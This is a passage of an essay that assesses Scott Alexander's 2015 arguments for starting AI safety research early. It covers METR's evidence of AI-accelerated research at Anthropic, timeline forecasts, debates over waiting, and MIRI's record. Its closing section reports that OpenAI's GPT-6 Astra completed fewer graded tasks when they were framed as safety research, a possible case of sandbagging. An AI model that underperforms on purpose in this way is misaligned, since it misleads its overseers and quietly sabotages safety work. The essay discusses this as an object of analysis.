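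Alexander supports this by saying that humans evolved from chimpanzees in a couple of million years, which he considers enough time to enlarge a brain and make it a little more efficient but not to redesign it. Humans and chimpanzees actually share an ancestor that lived perhaps six or seven million years ago. That is still brief compared with the tens of millions of years for which monkeys and apes have existed, so his point largely holds. It doesn't show that scale alone explains the difference in intelligence, because a small change in how a brain is organised, such as one that makes language possible, could have large effects.

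Alexander's comparison with dolphins is weaker. He calls them almost as intelligent as humans and says the two lines separated about fifty million years ago, from an ancestor probably not much cleverer than a rat. He argues that either both lines then evolved intelligence independently or the ancestor already had most of what was needed. A reader replied, "It's 'and,' not 'or.'" If both happened, the rat-like brain lacked whatever each line evolved later, and engineers might have to invent something similar. Biologists usually date the split to around ninety million years ago, which leaves even more time for those later changes.

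Alexander also cites a contested claim that one human population gained ten IQ points in a thousand years. His argument doesn't depend on this claim, since a ten-point difference between people is very weak evidence about what separates a person from a rat.

Alexander was right that scale would matter a great deal, since developers made much of their progress by training larger neural networks on more data. But his analogy leaves out that AI companies can profit from intermediate systems, the equivalent of an animal with fifty eyes. AI also has something like metabolic costs, because chips and electricity are expensive, and companies pay for them partly by selling systems that are far from superintelligent. The public has therefore seen many intermediate stages over several years.

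The record of those stages shows fast progress without a sudden leap. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons* gives an original doubling time of seven months and a later one of about three and a half, so growth rose from roughly threefold to tenfold a year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that several companies had by then trained models on a much larger scale than OpenAI's GPT-4 without producing a very large jump.

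New methods also contributed, along with scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models involved a new method as well as a bigger network, so AI progress did need some further inventions beyond a larger version of the rat's brain.

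### AI that speeds up AI research

METR has published the best evidence on self-improvement so far. In 2026 its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. They studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

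In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour.

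Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research moves faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. At a factor of ten, each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes, which is a bigger advantage than hiring ten times as many people. If better AI keeps making researchers faster, and they keep making better AI, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

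The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be poor guides to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz says someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace. AI's intermediate stages have been visible, but the newest are now visible mainly to the companies that build them.

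Anthropic may also have been slow to recognise the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is coming, which could rapidly accelerate AI progress, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software. According to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but how much this would speed up AI itself is much less well understood.

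Alexander's later work describes a takeoff that fits neither of his 2015 definitions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which is slower than "days to months" but far quicker than decades. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander said he expected automation to progress more slowly than this and suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

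By early 2026 the scenario looked somewhat too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. METR's estimate then suggested faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario.

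A takeoff of a year or two would leave time to test machines and repair many faults, but little time for the slow theoretical work Alexander wanted. His second reason therefore still largely holds even without a hard takeoff in his sense.

### Twenty-five years

For his last reason, Alexander assumes that AI will neither turn treacherous nor leap suddenly in ability. The median date for human-level AI in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 2040, 25 years after he was writing. People had been thinking about Pascal's Wager for 345 years without finding a general solution, and an AI might need solutions to a whole class of such problems. He says that even if 25 years of work would be enough, it isn't a lot of time.

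The comparison is not straightforward, because few people spent those 345 years working on the Wager full time, and none of them needed a solution that an engineer could use. If, on the other hand, it has resisted three centuries of serious effort, another 25 years may not help much. Beckstead and Thomas's proof suggests that there may be no clean solution. Alexander's argument works best for problems that can be solved, but only slowly, so that a larger team starting later couldn't make up the lost years.

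He also says that AI's founders gave themselves two months at the 1956 Dartmouth conference to teach computers to understand human language. This exaggerates their plan, which was for ten people to spend two months on several problems, including language, and make a significant advance on at least one. The plan was still very optimistic, and machine translation took decades to become useful. But this history could equally be evidence that human-level AI would arrive late, which would leave more time for safety research.

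The survey was a weak basis for a deadline. Its sample included people from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, who were probably more likely than most researchers to expect human-level AI soon. People who took the idea seriously may also have been more likely to reply. Even so, the average year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving was 2075, so they were far from certain that it would arrive by 2040.

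Grace and colleagues had a more mainstream sample. They surveyed 1,634 people who had presented work at major AI conferences, and 352 replied. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062. When the question was worded to ask about every occupation instead, the date was 2139, 77 years later. Respondents also ranked AI research as the hardest job on the list to automate, about eighty years away.

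Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, concluded that the experts were very unsure. The early end of their range mattered more than the middle for deciding when to start, and on the question about tasks they gave a 10% chance of success by 2026. Even so, most rejected claim 5. About 70% agreed that Stuart Russell's argument about badly aligned AI pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

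Recent forecasts give much earlier dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August. METR then published its estimate. Even in the group's most aggressive model, the chance of such a large acceleration by November had been below 4%.

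The November update forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was the update's biggest source, so doubts about that report apply to the forecast too. Alexander was more cautious in June, before METR published. He gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

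These forecasts are for different milestones, but all of them leave less time than Alexander assumed. His own even-odds date is 2034, 19 years after the essay, and the November forecast is 2027, 12 years after it.

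## Starting early or waiting: the objections, the models and the record

Alexander's reasons for urgency suggest that starting late could be dangerous, but starting early also has drawbacks. The economist Robin Hanson thinks these usually outweigh the benefits. He argued about AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, on the blog they shared in the 2000s. He restated his view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) and in his post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022).

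### The case for waiting

Hanson agrees that AI will eventually deserve a lot of attention, because it will be a big part of the world. He objects to the timing, because people will know more about the problem later and anyone who saves money now will have more to spend then. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million saved in 2015 would pay for about $2.7 million of research in 2035.

He also doubts that people can prepare much for a machine they can describe only in the abstract. Engineers have usually learned to control a system by studying how it does particular jobs. If a taxi firm used an AI to schedule its cars and the AI stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. Owners already know how to guard against managers who stop obeying them, and liability insurance covers bystanders hurt by a car or plane.

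Hanson imagines asking people in the year 1000 to build up a field of research on nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They would have had no idea where to begin. He says a field is worth building only when the time left before anyone needs it roughly matches the time it takes to build. He adds that early warnings could backfire, because people who have heard them for decades may dismiss them when the danger is real.

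Hanson conceded that acting now would be justified if human-level AI could appear in a single jump at any time. If it were on average 200 years away, the chance of such a jump would be 1 in 200 every year, which he accepted was high enough to act on. If it instead needed many small advances, it would take about 200 years, give or take 10%, and the work could wait. He thought small advances much more likely because most innovation happens that way. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800.

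Hanson was largely right that progress would be gradual, but he seems to have badly overestimated the time left until human-level AI, which in 2019 he put at least a century away. Progress since then has been mostly gradual, but gradual progress can still be fast. His own rule about when to build a field now supports Alexander's case for starting early. On the forecasts described earlier, the field would be needed only 12 to 19 years after 2015, and it took about ten years to grow from a few dozen people to about a thousand.

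### Knowing when to stop waiting

Anyone who waits to start AI safety work has to decide when to begin, and Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no event would make the right time clear. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10%. People in a group check whether anyone else looks worried before they react. A fire alarm lets them all react without embarrassment, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door.

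Yudkowsky expected many warning signs from AI but no clear signal that it was time to act. Even people about to make a breakthrough often think it is far off. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom thought human-level AI was very distant, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One predicted that programs would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50–60%, and within months one had reached about 70%.

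This is a good reply to people who plan to wait for a clear sign, but it doesn't show that early work achieves anything. Yudkowsky challenges those who think nothing can be done yet to produce a schedule. If aliens had announced that they would land in thirty years, he says, a government that planned to do nothing at first should at least be able to say what it would do later, and when.

He may also have been too pessimistic about the alarm. MIRI (2024) reported that after ChatGPT's release, policymakers and the public took extinction risk from AI more seriously than it had expected. In 2023 the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement placing that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But someone who had waited for that statement before starting safety work would have had four years left under the shortest current forecast and eleven under Alexander's.

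### Recruiting first

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked in 2014 which kinds of work people should do early and which later. His main reason for delay is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may find that another risk mattered more, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

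He gives four reasons for starting some kinds of work early:

- Course setting: a movement that is heading the wrong way loses less if it turns sooner.
- Self-improvement: a student who gets a degree at the start of a career has more years in which to use it.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting people early on could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some research has to happen in stages, as builders must finish one floor of a skyscraper before they start the next.

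Serial depth is the reason closest to Alexander's argument that 25 years may not be long enough, but Ord was less sure of it than of his other reasons. Based on examples from business, he thought it might justify starting only a couple of years ahead.

Ord guessed that research on a specific risk in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. If he was measuring both against the same later research, an hour of recruiting would be worth more than a hundred hours of research. He therefore wanted people to spend the next decade mainly on recruiting, training and setting priorities, and to leave most research on the problem itself to the decades after that.

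Ord used the same survey date as Alexander, 2040, but would have started the research later. Their plans still overlapped in practice, because Ord allowed for some early research to find out whether the risk was credible, earn academic respect and keep a movement together, and Alexander wanted researchers who would win over their colleagues. But they would have judged the results differently. On Ord's account, a 2015 paper that solved nothing could still be a success if it brought ten good researchers into the field.

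### A model of early and late arrival

Ord later added a reason to do more research early, which he credited to a colleague. Cotton-Barratt (2015) explains in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that nobody knows when AI will arrive. If it arrives early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra person makes more difference.

Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at AI arriving "later", 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and an extra researcher is worth ten times as much on a problem that gets a tenth of the work. He collected estimates from researchers at his institute:

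| Quantity | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "soon", divided by probability of "later" | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| How relevant today's work is to "soon", relative to "later" | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work that "later" will receive, relative to "soon" | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done on "later", relative to "soon" | 3 | 1–10 |

If extra work today doesn't affect how much work others do, "soon" work is worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, times as much as "later" work. AI is less likely to arrive early, but in that case researchers can see more clearly what would help, and few others will have time to contribute.

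Cotton-Barratt's growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. Someone who adds 1% to the research on a problem today then adds 1% to the total at every later date. The deadline no longer matters, and the ratio of the value of "soon" work to "later" work depends on how neglected each problem has been so far. That ratio is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so "later" work is worth about one and a half times as much as "soon" work.

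The inputs were rough guesses, and most came from only five people. The first calculation gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every quantity and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the two kinds of work had broadly similar value and that "soon" might deserve more attention than it was getting.

The result is less ambiguous if AI is more likely to arrive before 2035. The median ratio of 0.22 implies an 18% chance of "soon", assuming that AI arrives within 70 years. At 25%, the ratio is one third and the growth model breaks even. Anyone in 2015 who put the chance higher and accepted the other medians should therefore have favoured "soon" work under either assumption. At even odds, which are closer to current forecasts, the two results are 15 and 3.

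This supports Alexander's urgency more than his choice of subject. He wanted to study problems common to broad classes of minds. Cotton-Barratt thought people preparing for AI to arrive early might do better to assume a particular kind of AI, so that they would at least have solved some cases. The useful assumption would have been large neural networks trained on text, which few people would have picked in 2015. Cotton-Barratt's model also compares two kinds of research, so it doesn't cover Hanson's suggestion to save the money.

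Ord returned to the question in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. His median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world was 2038, but his 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years away. Given this uncertainty, he recommends a mix of projects. Governments and universities should do more to prepare for an early arrival, while specialists may be neglecting work that takes five years or more to produce results. A book, for instance, takes about five years to have an effect. Ord saw a one-in-five chance that AI would transform the world before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic came out eight months later, and anyone who shortens their forecast because of it should discount slow projects more heavily.

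### What MIRI's research produced

MIRI tested claim 4 more directly than anyone else. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematics of idealised reasoners and decision-makers, which is close to what Alexander recommended. One of its papers showed that a formal system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities with almost no error, although a classic theorem forbids a consistent system from defining its own truth. Another result showed that two programs that can read each other's code can each prove that the other will cooperate, and so both cooperate in a game where selfish players would normally betray each other. In 2016 MIRI researchers published a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

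These are real advances in logic and decision theory, but an engineer can't learn from any of them how to align a language model. One mathematician whose work led to the cooperation result sees little connection between agent foundations and the AI that companies are now building.

MIRI turned to more engineering-heavy research in 2017, and in December 2020 its leaders said that this effort had "largely failed". They did not mean the older theoretical work, which continued with a team of the same size. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public had proved willing to listen. By December, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress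 towards AI that is smarter than people.

Defenders of the theoretical work say it is too early to give up. They argue that machine-learning researchers now study problems that theorists identified first, and that methods for aligning human-level AI may fail on superintelligence. The work is also cheap, and the mathematicians who do it might not be good at machine learning. One reader of MIRI's announcement estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. Slow progress by a small group with similar ideas doesn't prove that the problem is hopeless. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it.

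That is a fair defence of continuing the research, but it gives little support to claim 4. Ten years of early theoretical research produced no method that developers rely on, and the organisation that knew that research best no longer expected it to succeed in time.

### More people and more money

The field has grown roughly as Ord hoped. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. A commenter who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such research then, which would make today's combined total about 37 times as large. The increase may be greater, since another commenter thought the survey could be missing a third to half of today's researchers. Very few of them do the work Alexander recommended. The active organisations listed under agent foundations have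 eight staff in total.

Funding has risen by a similar factor. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave $409 million in 2025, about 34 times the combined $12 million of the two main institutes' budgets and Musk's gift in 2015. Coefficient Giving expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, although this may include work on other catastrophic risks. Funding could rise much further. TNW reports a projection that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could give about $37 billion a year to all causes.

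Hanson was therefore right that later researchers would have far more to spend. But this money did not come from people who had saved their 2015 budgets, and much of the next wave of funding depends on the value of the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. Money also can't immediately buy experienced people. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger says that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that research groups such as Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. Early recruits helped to build such groups. How much of the field's growth they caused is uncertain, because the number of technical researchers rose fastest after 2020, as language models made the subject concrete.

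### Did the early warnings help?

Two retrospectives on the forum LessWrong in August 2026 judged the early community very differently. For one of them, Claude assessed how well the predictions had held up in four documents written before 2015, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2006 paper by Yudkowsky. It concluded that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described the problem mostly correctly but the technology mostly incorrectly, which fits what happened to Alexander's three example problems. But the writer had not checked Claude's assessments or asked it to grade sceptics such as Hanson in the same way, so the exercise can't show that the worriers predicted better than their critics.

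Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote the other, a multi-part history that draws on his memories, public writings and two journalists' books. He accuses people who feared advanced AI of doing a great deal to speed it up. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, whose fund invested in the company. Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first, and the two men helped to found OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also traces OpenAI's founding to warnings of doom. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million and MIRI $3.75 million.

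In *What just happened?* (2026), the second part of his history, Ngo follows the researchers who joined these companies to work on safety. At OpenAI they developed a way to train language models on people's ratings of their answers. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI later used the method in ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI. Some researchers justified such work by arguing that faster progress now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. Ngo thinks people used this argument to defend speeding up whatever they already wanted to work on.

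Paul Christiano, a leader of that research, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo isn't certain that the acceleration was bad. Some of his readers added that AI is easier to improve than to align, so any successful warning was likely to attract people who wanted to build AI.

Even so, Ord and Cotton-Barratt left out the risk this charge raises, that early safety work may bring the danger closer. This is a bigger problem for Ord's strategy than for Alexander's, because efforts to interest rich and ambitious people in AI helped to create the companies now racing to build it, while theoretical work on Pascal's Wager gave nobody a better product. Alexander had doubted that more publicity would help, and he criticised OpenAI's original plan to share its technology openly.

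### Leaving the research to AI

Today people who argue for waiting usually plan to have AI systems do the alignment research. Hanson's reasons all seem to apply, since the researchers would know more, their labour would be cheap and they would have real machines to study. If AI made alignment researchers ten times as fast, Cotra's rough estimate of the effect on researchers at Anthropic, they could repeat the eleven years of work since 2015 in a little over a year.

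The plan depends on trusting the AI that does the work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) guesses that researchers have completed 10–20% of the task and are not on course to finish in time, but it still expresses discomfort with letting AI align itself unsupervised.

OpenAI reported a reason for such caution in November 2026. Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it presented them as research on making AI more capable.

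The two figures alone don't show why the model did less, so they don't establish a treacherous turn. But a company that relied on such a model without noticing the shortfall could abandon a promising line of safety research that the model had never properly tried.
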